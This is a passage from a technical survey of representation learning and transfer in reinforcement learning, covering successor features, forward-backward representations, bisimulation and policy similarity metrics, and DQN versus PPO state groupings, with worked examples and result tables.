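The dot product gives the value of an old policy under a new reward, but that policy may be poor at obtaining the reward. Barreto and colleagues therefore have the agent store successor features for several policies, each learned on an earlier task. For every available action, the agent calculates the reward it would get by taking that action and then following each old policy, and it chooses the action with the highest result. Barreto and colleagues proved that this combined policy does at least as well as every old one, apart from estimation error, and it can do better than all of them. For example, in a corridor with a reward at each end, an agent with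 one policy for going left and another for going right will head for the nearer end.

### What the transfer bound promises

Let $w_i$ be the weights of the new task and $w_j$ those of the tasks the agent has already solved. Barreto and colleagues proved that

$$Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^\pi(s,a)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big).$$

The left side is the return the agent loses by using the combined policy instead of the best policy for the new task. On the right, $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector, $\min_j\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert$ is the distance to the most similar solved task, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. The factor in front grows as the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

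With $\gamma=0.9$, that factor is 20. If the longest feature vector has length 1, the values are exact and the nearest solved task is 0.1 away, the agent's return is at most 2 below optimal. This is a useful guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no return can then exceed 10. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is 10, which is already the largest possible loss, so it provides no guarantee.

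The bound depends on the distance between tasks, so it formalises the maze experiments' finding that ReLU representations transferred best to goals similar to the training goal. It also avoids a weakness of complexity reduction, which changes when every feature is doubled. The bound stays the same because the weights halve.

In one experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms, and the rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much as agents that reused old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning agents. Agents performed well sooner with features learned from the first 20 tasks than with hand-made features that expressed the rewards exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active in more places and so gave the agent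 more to learn from. If so, the usefulness of features depends on more than whether they can express the reward.

In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others that it never trained on. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had built the test rewards into the representation.

### Effective dimension and states the agent has not sampled

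The transfer bound takes the estimation error $\epsilon$ as given. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) studies where such errors come from when the agent has observed returns from only some states. It fits a linear value function to those returns and bounds its average error over all states. The environment, policy and reward stay the same, so "generalisation" here means estimating values for unsampled states.

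Write the features of all $S$ states as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. Let $P_\Phi$ be the projection onto the value functions these features can express, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 for state $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}}(\Phi)=S\max_i\lVert P_\Phi e_i\rVert^2.$$

The squared length measures how much the fitted value of state $i$ depends on a sample from that state. The effective dimension is at least the rank of $\Phi$ and at most the number of states.

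In the food and water example, the squared length is 2/3 for every state, so the effective dimension is 2, the lowest possible with two independent features. If one feature is instead active only in A and the other in both B and C, the rank is still 2, but the squared length for A is 1 and the effective dimension rises to 3. With these features, samples from B and C give no information about A, however many are taken.

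Let $n$ be the number of samples, $k$ the number of features and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the returns. Let $E$ be the average squared error of the best possible linear fit and $E_{\max}$ its largest squared error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most about

$$E+\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n}E+\frac{\sigma^2k}{n}+\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n^2}E_{\max}.$$

The first term would remain even with unlimited data, so a low effective dimension is not enough. A single feature that is constant across states has an effective dimension of 1, but it can only assign every state the same value.

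Le Lan and colleagues compared a 20 by 20 grid with a torus, which is the same grid with its opposite edges joined. They used the leading singular vectors of each successor representation as features. With equal numbers of features, the rank was the same in both environments. The effective dimension was close to its minimum on the torus, but much higher on the grid when there were many features. Value estimates based on 300 samples were significantly more accurate on the torus.

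They also measured the effective dimension of the 512-unit layer in five Atari agents, including DQN and Rainbow, on 60 games. The lower an agent's effective dimension, the higher it scored, with no exceptions among the five. Two unrelated rankings of five agents would match exactly only once in 120 times, but the agents used different training algorithms, which could have affected both effective dimension and score. The scores also come from the games the agents trained on.

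A more direct test trained an agent on recorded play with an added loss meant to lower the effective dimension. The agent's average return over 17 games rose significantly, and its effective dimension was lower for the first 80 iterations. But the loss also prevented the collapse in rank that Kumar and colleagues had described, so it is unclear which change raised the return.

### Where the features come from

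Neither bound explains how to find good features. One idea is to keep whatever helps to predict the future and discard the rest. Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, tested it with PI-SAC, an agent that learns continuous movements from images. Its auxiliary task produces a compressed summary $Z$ of past observations and planned actions, $X$, which should predict future observations and rewards, $Y$. The task minimises

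$$\beta\,I(X;Z\mid Y)-I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The second term rewards information about the future. The first penalises information about the past that has no bearing on the future, and a larger $\beta$ makes this penalty stronger.

Lee and colleagues ran frozen-transfer tests between tasks with the same dynamics. More compressed representations transferred substantially better from Cartpole Balance, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, to Swingup, where the pole starts hanging down and the cart must first swing it up. They also transferred substantially better from standing to walking with a simulated walker. Compression made less difference from walking to standing, perhaps because a walking agent has already encountered most of what standing requires.

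Training a new PI-SAC agent from scratch on the second task still took fewer samples than using any of the frozen representations. None of these transfers therefore met the standard of the maze experiments, where a frozen encoder had to beat an agent trained from scratch. Among the frozen representations, compressed ones did better. Each curve averaged only five runs, and the researchers turned off image augmentation on Cartpole to make the benefit of compression more visible.

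*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* compared ten ways of obtaining features for agents that must act on a new reward without further training, using 13 tasks in four simulated environments. Only features based on the Laplacian, a description of how states connect, worked consistently. They gave 74 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the same data with the real reward. In the maze experiments, however, an auxiliary task based on the Laplacian had produced the worst ReLU representations, so the Laplacian's usefulness can depend on the kind of transfer.

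A probe could mislead here. In a two-dimensional maze, the agent's coordinates $(x,y)$ describe its state completely, so a linear probe for position would get a perfect score. Yet successor features built on these coordinates could not solve the task, because a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can only reward going further in one direction and cannot be highest at a goal in the middle of the maze. On a ring of any number of states, by contrast, two features are enough to reach every state if they are the sine and cosine of the agent's angle.

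### One representation for every reward

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning the features and their successor features together, without any rewards. Their forward-backward (FB) representation consists of two networks. $B(s)$ turns a state into $d$ numbers. $F(s,a,z)$ turns a state, an action and a task vector $z$ into another $d$ numbers, and the policy $\pi_z$ takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The networks train until

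$$F(s_0,a_0,z)^\top B(s)\,\rho(s)\approx M^{\pi_z}(s_0,a_0,s),$$

where $M^{\pi_z}$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$ under that policy and $\rho(s)$ is the frequency of $s$ in the training data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes $F$ as a summary of where the agent is likely to go, and $B$ as a summary of the routes to a state.

When a reward $r$ arrives, the agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over the data to obtain its task vector $z_r$. If the approximation is exact, then

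$$F(s_0,a_0,z_r)^\top z_r=\sum_s M^{\pi_{z_r}}(s_0,a_0,s)\,r(s).$$

The right side is the value of $\pi_{z_r}$ under the new reward. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function, which makes it optimal.

Setting $z$ to $B$ of a goal sends the agent there, and subtracting the $B$ vectors of other places from $z$ keeps it away from them. Both methods worked in Touati and Ollivier's experiments, which included the Atari game Ms. Pacman with 148 possible goals. Performance rose with $d$, and at the best setting it matched that of agents trained specifically to reach goals. With $d=25$ in a small maze, the agent often stopped right beside its goal, because 25 dimensions are too few to distinguish neighbouring states well. In the comparison of ten feature types, FB did better than all of them, reaching 81 per cent of the performance of the agent trained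 with the real reward.

### Can such a representation be learned?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward (FB) representation needs at least one dimension for every pair of state and action. An environment with three states and three actions needs at least nine dimensions, and a continuous environment needs infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted value of the best policy can be wrong by any amount for some rewards.

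This is less damaging than it sounds, because a value estimate can be badly wrong and still rank the actions correctly. Touati and Ollivier had also proved a guarantee for imperfect representations, in which the loss grows with the approximation error and the size of the reward. That guarantee is compatible with the new result, but it doesn't ensure that the error will be small.

The other objection is that FB's training may not converge. $F$ has to predict where a policy leads, but the policy depends on $F$, so the target moves whenever $F$ changes. When an agent evaluates a fixed policy exactly, each round of updates shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, which guarantees that the estimates converge. Zheng and colleagues showed that this argument fails for FB, but they left open whether FB converges.

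They tested convergence in an environment with three states, small enough to calculate the right answers. From the starting state, one action stays there and the other two lead to dead ends. They used four error measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Successor-measure error | Predicted and true visits, relative to the data |
| Value error | Predicted and true values of the best policy |
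| Policy divergence | The learned policy and the best one |
| Equivariance error | Predicted values before and after rescaling the reward or adding a constant |

The equivariance error can be measured without knowing the correct solution, because doubling every reward must double every value. After 100,000 training steps, the successor-measure error was still 0.04, the policy divergence 0.01 and the equivariance error 0.0001. FB had therefore not reached an exact solution, but the practical effect was small. If the best policy always takes one action, a divergence of 0.01 means the learned policy takes that action about 99 per cent of the time.

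The proposed remedy, one-step FB, learns to predict where the agent will go under the policy that collected the data. That policy is fixed, so the circularity disappears and $F$ no longer needs $z$ as an input. For a new reward, the agent takes the action that would be best if it followed the old policy afterwards. In the three-state environment, all the errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps, but the comparison is uneven because making predictions for one fixed policy is easier than making them for the best policy for every reward. One-step FB can also miss the best policy when finding it takes several rounds of improvement.

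The main experiments covered ten simulated domains, each with four or five tasks. The scores use different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the best of five other methods.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
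| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant in a maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Several objects, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

One-step FB beat FB in eight of the ten domains, and its score averaged 1.4 times FB's. Without the quadruped and the Jaco arm, the average falls to about 1.2. Several of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs. Other methods, mostly ones that explicitly learn distances to goals, scored best on the four maze and object tasks without images. The best representation therefore still depended on which rewards it had to serve.

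Zheng and colleagues report successor-measure errors for the three-state environment and returns for the ten larger domains, so these results don't establish that a smaller error predicts better transfer. A direct test would measure both error and transfer for many representations in the same environment.

### Rewards the features cannot express

With a limited number of features, successor-feature methods guarantee an optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features. For other rewards, they project the reward onto the features and apply the best policy for the projected reward, as *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes.

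On the three-state chain, suppose B gives a reward of 1 and the other states give 0. No weights for food and water can produce these rewards, because C has both and its reward would have to be the sum of A's and B's. The closest fit assigns -1/3 to A, 2/3 to B and 1/3 to C, so the agent would treat C as half as good as B even though C gives no reward. If A and B each give 1 and C gives -1, the closest fit is zero everywhere. The agent would then value all policies equally, even though it should avoid C. The same happens in FB when a reward is uncorrelated with $B$.

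Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the transfer bound to such rewards by adding a term based on the largest difference between the true reward and the projected one. When only B gives a reward, this difference is 1/3, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it adds 6.7 to the possible loss. They also proposed using the rewards of the training tasks as the features, which covers any new task whose reward is a weighted sum of theirs. Touati and Ollivier suggest computing $B$ from only the part of the state that determines the reward. In Ms. Pacman they used the agent's position, so that the few dimensions would not be used to represent the rest of the screen.

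Some objectives cannot be written as a sum of rewards. If an agent must visit every state equally often, for example, the value of one visit depends on its other visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfectly trained FB representation may contain no good policy for such an objective. The paper's version of FB also learns policies that act partly at random, and searches among them once the objective is given.

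All these methods also assume the environment stays the same. If a door closes between B and C, the agent can no longer reach C from A, and the 0.81 in the first table should be 0. No choice of weights can correct that, because the error is in the predicted visits. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) mentions recent work that extends FB to changing dynamics, but the guarantees described here do not cover such changes.

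## Which states the network treats as the same

Lehnert and colleagues compared ways of grouping nine cells, in which any two cells were either merged or kept apart. A neural network rarely merges states completely, but it places some much closer together than others. What the agent learns in one state carries over to states placed close to it, which helps if they require the same behaviour and causes mistakes if they don't. Researchers can therefore judge a representation by which states it places close together, but they first have to choose among several incompatible rules for deciding which states belong together.

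### What each rule merges on a 2 by 2 grid

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left cell of a 2 by 2 grid and earns a reward of 1 for entering the top right cell, which ends the episode. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) uses almost the same grid to introduce three of the rules.

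The strictest is bisimulation. Two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if every action $a$ earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group $C$ of bisimilar states:

$$r(s,a)=r(t,a),\qquad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a).$$

On this grid, bisimulation merges no cells. Moving up from the bottom right cell earns the reward, but moving up from the top left cell hits a wall. Bisimulation is more useful when observations contain irrelevant detail. If the grid's background were sometimes red and sometimes blue, and the colour affected nothing, it would merge the red and blue versions of each cell.

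An MDP homomorphism also lets actions swap roles. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes an environment's states, actions, transitions and rewards.) A reflection in the diagonal from start to goal swaps the bottom right and top left cells. If up also swaps with right, and down with left, every move has the same result as before. The homomorphism therefore merges these two cells, which are both one step from the goal.

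Policy symmetry merges states in which the agent takes the same action. Up and right are equally good first moves. If the agent goes up, policy symmetry merges the start with the bottom right cell, where up is also the best move, and keeps the top left cell separate.

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a distance that also takes later actions into account. Their policy similarity metric is

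$$d^*(x,y)=\mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\big)+\gamma\,\mathcal W_1(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid x),P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid y)\big).$$

The first term compares the best actions in the two states, and the second compares the states that follow, discounted by $\gamma$. If transitions are deterministic, $\mathcal W_1(d^*)$ is the distance between the two next states. Otherwise, it is the average distance between the two sets of possible next states when they are matched to make that average as small as possible.

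Suppose two different actions count as 1, the end of an episode counts as different from any action, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the start, the agent goes up and then right. From the bottom right cell, it goes up and the episode ends. The first actions match and the second do not, so the distance between the two states is $0+0.9\times1=0.9$.

| Rule | Start and bottom right | Start and top left | Bottom right and top left |
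|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| MDP homomorphism | Separate | Separate | Merged |
| Policy symmetry | Merged | Separate | Separate |
| Policy similarity | Distance 0.9 | Distance 1.9 | Distance 1 |

All of these rules depend on the reward, so a harmless merger can become harmful when the reward moves, as on the 3 by 3 grid.

### Jumping over unseen obstacles

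Agarwal and colleagues wanted to compare states from different environments, which bisimulation can do badly because it compares rewards. Suppose two environments both require the agent to go up and then right, but each step earns 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. A bisimulation metric turns the yes-or-no rule into a distance by adding up differences in reward. Under the best policy, the distance between the two starting states is $2+0.9\times2=3.8$, but the distance from the first environment's starting state to the second environment's second state is only $2+0.9\times1=2.9$. An agent that copied the action of its nearest match would wrongly go right first. Under policy similarity, the distance between the two starting states is 0.

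Agarwal and colleagues also proved a guarantee for this kind of copying. Let $\tilde x_y$ be the nearest match for a new state $y$, let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that copies the best action from the nearest match, and let $Y_t$ be the states it visits. Then

$$E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\tilde\pi(Y_t),\pi^*(Y_t)\big)\Big]\le\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d^*(\tilde x_y,y).$$

The left side is the discounted amount by which the copied policy disagrees with the best one. With $\gamma=0.9$, it cannot exceed 10, and the factor on the right is 19, so the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below about 0.53. If the distance is 0, the copied policy is optimal. Calculating the distance requires already knowing the best policy in the new environment, so in practice a network has to learn from its training environments which states belong together and apply this to new environments.

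The jumping task tests whether an agent can generalise from a few examples. The agent sees a picture of a floor with one obstacle on it. It can move right or jump, and it has to jump at exactly the right distance from the obstacle. With 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, there are 286 versions of the task. The agent learned from optimal solutions to 18 of them and had to solve the other 268 without further training. An optimal path has 57 steps but only one jump, so the agent saw only 18 examples of jumping.

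The researchers added an auxiliary task that takes each state on the path through one training version, pulls the most similar state from another version closer to it, and pushes the rest away. They call the result policy similarity embeddings. Some agents also trained with RandConv, which augments the data by passing the images through random filters. In the "wide" split the training versions surround most of the test versions, in the "narrow" split the agent has to extrapolate, and in the random split the 18 training versions are a random sample. The table gives the percentage of unseen versions solved, averaged over 100 runs.

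| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| RandConv | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| RandConv and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| RandConv and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Policy similarity raised success from 50.7 to 87.0 per cent on the wide split, while bisimulation lowered it. The researchers chose each method's settings using 54 of the unseen versions in the wide split, but the same settings also produced gains on the other two splits. Without augmentation, policy similarity did not help on the narrow split.

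A good similarity metric helped only when training got the network to adopt it. When the researchers replaced the pulling and pushing with a squared loss, which tries to reproduce every distance exactly, policy similarity with RandConv solved only 17.5 per cent of the wide split. That was worse than bisimulation trained the same way (41.4 per cent) and far worse than RandConv alone. In plots of the representations, the original method brought together states at the same distance from the obstacle, whereas the squared loss aligned only the states in which the agent jumps. This difference may explain the result.

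Training a network to ignore a difference that matters can make the agent generalise worse. In another form of the task, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. RandConv changes colours at random, which encourages the network to ignore them, and agents trained with it solved only 6.2 per cent of the unseen versions with red obstacles. Agents trained with policy similarity alone solved 37.9 per cent, and adding RandConv reduced this to 29.8 per cent.

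The method can compare states using imperfect policies. In the original task, it still worked well when the policies used to measure similarity took the wrong action 40 per cent of the time, though the agent itself still learned from correct actions. Agarwal and colleagues also tried it on simulated robots with moving videos in the background. No optimal policy was available there, so they measured similarity with policies the agents had learned earlier. Average scores with unseen videos rose on all six tasks, even compared with agents that started from those same policies.

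### How close DQN comes to the bisimulation ideal

Policy similarity had to be trained into the network. In *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek (2021) examined the representation a DQN agent learns without such training. They defined an ideal representation as one in which the distance between any two states is proportional to their bisimulation distance. They scored representations by the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances over all pairs of states, so the ideal scores 1.

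The test used a 3 by 3 grid with a reward in the centre, where the agent could turn or step forward. Each observation included the agent's position, its direction and an irrelevant feature with five possible values. At first, the network grouped states by their immediate reward. The correlation with the bisimulation distances then rose for a while, but fell again as the network increasingly grouped states by their action values. The correlation never reached 1 in any experiment.

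This drift is understandable because DQN is trained to predict action values. But merging states with similar values can hurt performance when the task changes, as in the maze experiments.

To find out whether staying close to the ideal is better, Albers and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that pulls the distances towards it. In one small network, this raised the final correlation from 0.11 to 0.98. They then tested networks trained with this loss in two ways.

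In the first test, the irrelevant feature took new values from a range up to 1,000 times as wide as in training. Networks trained with the loss generally chose the best action more often when the range was small or moderate, but less often when it was very large. The average distances between states help explain this. In a representation grouped by action values, states with different best actions are 0.333 apart and states with the same best action are 0.175 apart. In the bisimulation ideal, these distances are 0.144 and 0.141, which leaves little margin between states that need different actions. The networks had not learned to ignore the irrelevant feature completely, so an extreme value could still shift the representation enough to change the agent's choice.

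The second test was frozen transfer to a version of the grid where the agent's moves worked differently. Networks trained with the auxiliary loss estimated the new action values more accurately, except for very small ones.

Because the researchers changed the representation deliberately, their results are stronger evidence than a correlation between trained agents. However, their loss requires the exact bisimulation distance between every pair of states, which they could calculate only because the grid is tiny and fully known. Those distances also encode which feature is irrelevant, so the improvement in the first test is less impressive than it looks, and the result on changed dynamics is more informative.

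### Behavioural metrics with distracting backgrounds

In larger environments, researchers have to estimate such distances while the agent learns. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods for doing this on 370 combinations of simulated robot task and distraction. The distractions included random noise and photographs or videos behind the robot. The paper also tested two agents that use no behavioural metric, namely SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, and DeepMDP, which extends SAC by also predicting the next reward and the next representation.

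Earlier studies had mostly judged these methods by their returns, so Luo and colleagues introduced a direct measure of whether an encoder filters out the distraction. Let Pos be the average distance between the representations of the same state with different distractions, and Neg the average distance between the representations of two randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}.$$

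Suppose that changing the video behind a walking robot moves the agent's representation by 1 on average, while the representations of two random observations are 4 apart on average. The denoising factor is then $(4-1)/(4+1)=0.6$. It would be 1 if the video had no effect on the representation, and 0 if changing the video moved the representation as far as switching to a random observation. Dynamics awareness, the measure from the maze experiments, has a similar formula but compares random pairs with successive states.

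SimSR, a metric method, had the best returns and denoising factors on most tasks where the agent received numbers instead of images. RAP, another metric method, did best on most image tasks. But SAC and DeepMDP also did well, and DBC, a metric method that researchers often use as a baseline, came last.

Luo and colleagues traced much of SimSR's success to parts of the method other than its metric. SimSR also predicts the next representation and rescales each representation to a fixed length. When they added a similar rescaling step, layer normalisation, to DeepMDP, it performed about as well as SimSR. On a hard task in which a finger turns an object, DeepMDP's return rose from 168 to 926, compared with 917 for SimSR with layer normalisation.

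Luo and colleagues then isolated the metric by training a separate encoder on it alone, using data collected by a SAC agent. This also removed a problem with the denoising factor, which depends on which states the agent visits. An agent that keeps returning to similar states under different noise can get a much higher factor without having a better encoder. Encoders trained only on a metric filtered out some of the distraction, but less than encoders trained only to predict the next representation. Adding a metric to that prediction generally did not improve the filtering further.

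One theoretical explanation is that the five methods use simplified bisimulation metrics, which consider only the current policy's behaviour and may not remove all irrelevant noise, even when the policy is optimal. An exact metric would remove all of it but is very hard to estimate.

The tests on unseen backgrounds also weaken the earlier case for metrics. Many studies had trained agents with grey videos and tested them on different grey videos. Even SAC lost little of its return there, so a good result in that setting is weak evidence that the metric helps. Unseen colour videos were considerably harder. All the methods struggled with unseen still images, probably because agents trained with one fixed image had seen too little variety.

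These findings don't contradict the jumping-task results, because the five methods rely largely on rewards and compare states within one environment, while policy similarity compares actions across several. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a reward-based metric made generalisation worse.

### DQN and PPO in a labyrinth

Halvagal and colleagues examined whether different algorithms group states by different rules, a question that neither the Delft study nor the study of distractions addressed. They used a maze that neuroscientists had built to study how mice navigate. The agent sees the maze from above and must choose the correct one of two branches six times to reach the goal. The maze is a branching tree with many symmetries, and the researchers could work out exactly which positions an MDP homomorphism merges.

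Two networks learned to solve the maze, one trained with DQN and the other with PPO. Both had two convolutional and two fully connected layers of the same sizes, and their architectures differed only in their outputs.

To compare the networks, Halvagal and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each layer, they recorded the activations for every state, subtracted the average, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of states. They then averaged the similarities of the pairs that a given rule would merge and compared the result with the average over all pairs.

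On the 2 by 2 grid, suppose that the bottom right and top left cells have a similarity of 0.9, and that each has a similarity of 0.1 with the start. The average over the three pairs is 0.37. The pair that the homomorphism merges is far above this average and the pair that policy symmetry merges is below it, so this network groups states by the environment's symmetry. The method compares only the patterns of similarity, so it can compare two networks whose individual units do not correspond.

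In the labyrinth, DQN's representations were very similar for states that the homomorphism merges, but not for states that merely share a best action. PPO's representations were similar for states with the same best action, and much less so for symmetric states.

The two rules overlap. The homomorphism merges 2.4 per cent of all pairs of states, while 30 per cent of all pairs share a best action. Of the merged pairs, 62 per cent also share a best action, which explains why DQN shows some similarity between states with the same best action. But the homomorphism merges only 5 per cent of the pairs that share a best action, so the overlap cannot account for PPO's pattern.

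DQN and PPO also differ in their data, since DQN reuses stored experience and PPO learns only from its current behaviour. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but uses only current behaviour like PPO. They trained it in a smaller maze and retrained the other two agents there. SARSA grouped states by symmetry, like DQN, so the difference seems to come from learning values rather than from the source of the data. However, SARSA needed an extra reward for getting closer to the goal, which may have encouraged the network to group symmetric states because they are equally far from the goal.

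It is less certain that DQN recognises the symmetry itself. Symmetric states always have the same value under the best policy, and Halvagal and colleagues point out that grouping this maze's states by value produces the same groups as the homomorphism. The network may be grouping states only by expected reward, which would fit the drift towards values that Albers and colleagues observed. Symmetric states also cannot have identical representations where their best actions differ, because DQN would then choose the same action in both.

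The researchers looked for the same pattern in two other environments, CartPole and the Atari game Pong, by comparing states with their mirror images. Only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs, and in Pong the effect was slight. In CartPole, both DQN and PPO grouped states by action. PPO also did so in Pong, but only in its last layers.

The same network can group states differently depending on how the task is described. Halvagal and colleagues described a small maze to the language model Qwen2.5-72B in six formats and examined its internal activations. States with the same best action had similar activations in every format. Symmetric states stood out only when the description made the maze's structure visible, most clearly when the maze was drawn as a tree.

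In the labyrinth, DQN and PPO produced the same behaviour from differently organised representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can also match another's output while its own representation is badly organised. (This is a different Kumar from the one who studied effective rank.) Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that ordinary training tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces and to mix concepts that should be independent. The main evidence comes from small networks that each generate a single image. Users of a website called Picbreeder had evolved one that draws a skull by repeatedly choosing images they found interesting, and the researchers trained a network of the same design to reproduce it. The pictures looked identical, but the evolved network represented the skull's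 symmetry from its early layers on, whereas the trained one did so only at its output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. The researchers call this a toy domain and did not test reinforcement learning agents. For larger models they rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour, such as GPT-3 adding up pens and pencils correctly but not chickens and ducks. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts the opposite for very large models, because separating what they learn into independent parts lets them store far more in a limited space.

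### Transfer between Atari games

If DQN captures the structure of an environment and PPO captures only which actions to take, DQN should transfer better to a game with a similar structure. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, which all have some mirror symmetry. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer and continued training on another game, with three random seeds per combination. The figures are average scores over the last 200 episodes.

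| Transfer | DQN, new game only | DQN, after transfer | PPO, new game only | PPO, after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong to Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders to Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout to Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | -1.67 |
| Space Invaders to Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | -2.05 |
| Breakout to Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
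| Pong to Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

Earlier training helped DQN in five of the six cases and PPO in one, but most of the differences were small. Of DQN's five gains, only the one from Space Invaders to Breakout was larger than the standard deviations of the scores being compared. PPO's two large losses and DQN's one large loss were all on Pong.

DQN's score halved when it transferred from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the symmetry changes direction between these games: Space Invaders is roughly the same when mirrored left to right, and Pong when mirrored top to bottom. But the symmetry also changes direction between Breakout and Pong, and DQN's score rose slightly whichever of those games it learned first. The change in symmetry therefore doesn't explain all the results. Tyo and Lipton had also found that transfer between two Atari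 games can help in one direction and not in the other.

The length of training mattered too. When agents trained on the first game for 200 million steps before switching, transfer was neutral or harmful, though the researchers ran this test with only one seed.

Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and their evidence for it is limited. They compared only a few algorithms, which differ in much more than how they group states. They also measured symmetry in Pong agents from a public collection but transfer in agents they trained themselves, so the results do not show that the networks with more symmetry transferred better. They leave for future work the direct test of training PPO with an auxiliary loss that brings symmetric states together and seeing whether its transfer improves.

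### One action or the whole future

PPO and policy similarity both group states by what the agent should do, but their groupings are quite different. PPO's poor transfer therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the large gains that policy similarity produced in the jumping task.

PPO groups states by a single action. In the jumping task, grouping states this way would put nearly all of them together, because the agent moves right in all but one step. If the agent should jump after five more steps in one state and after ten in another, the best action now is to move right in both, so policy symmetry merges them. Policy similarity also counts later actions, which differ after five steps and again after ten. With $\gamma=0.9$, the distance between the two states is $0.9^5+0.9^{10}=0.94$, leaving aside how the episodes end. To keep them apart, the network has to represent how far away the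 obstacle is.

Comparing later actions during training helps, even though an agent needs only the current action to play. The likely reason is that 18 examples of jumping are too few for a network to learn what they have in common. When training compares whole sequences, every step before the jump provides information about the distance to the obstacle. The squared-loss experiment supports this, since the network trained with that loss aligned only the states in which the agent jumps and solved few unseen versions.

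The transfer tasks also differed. A new obstacle position leaves the actions and their purpose unchanged, so a grouping based on the right sequence of actions still applies. Moving from Breakout to Pong changes the objects, the available actions and the aim, and the researchers had to replace the output layer. Knowing which states called for the same move in Breakout then helps little, though some of the game's geometry may still apply. The jumping agents also had to act in the new setting without further training, whereas the Atari agents kept learning and could correct a bad grouping.

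The experiments cannot show which of these differences matters most, because the differences changed together. To separate them, researchers could train encoders that group states by one action, by the whole future or by symmetry, and test each on both new layouts and new games.

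## Predicting performance on unseen Procgen levels

The jumping task has only 286 versions, so a researcher can list them all. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with a practically endless supply of levels. A generator uses a random seed to set each level's layout, its images and where objects and enemies appear. Every game shows the agent a 64 by 64 colour image and offers the same 15 actions, though some actions do nothing in some games.

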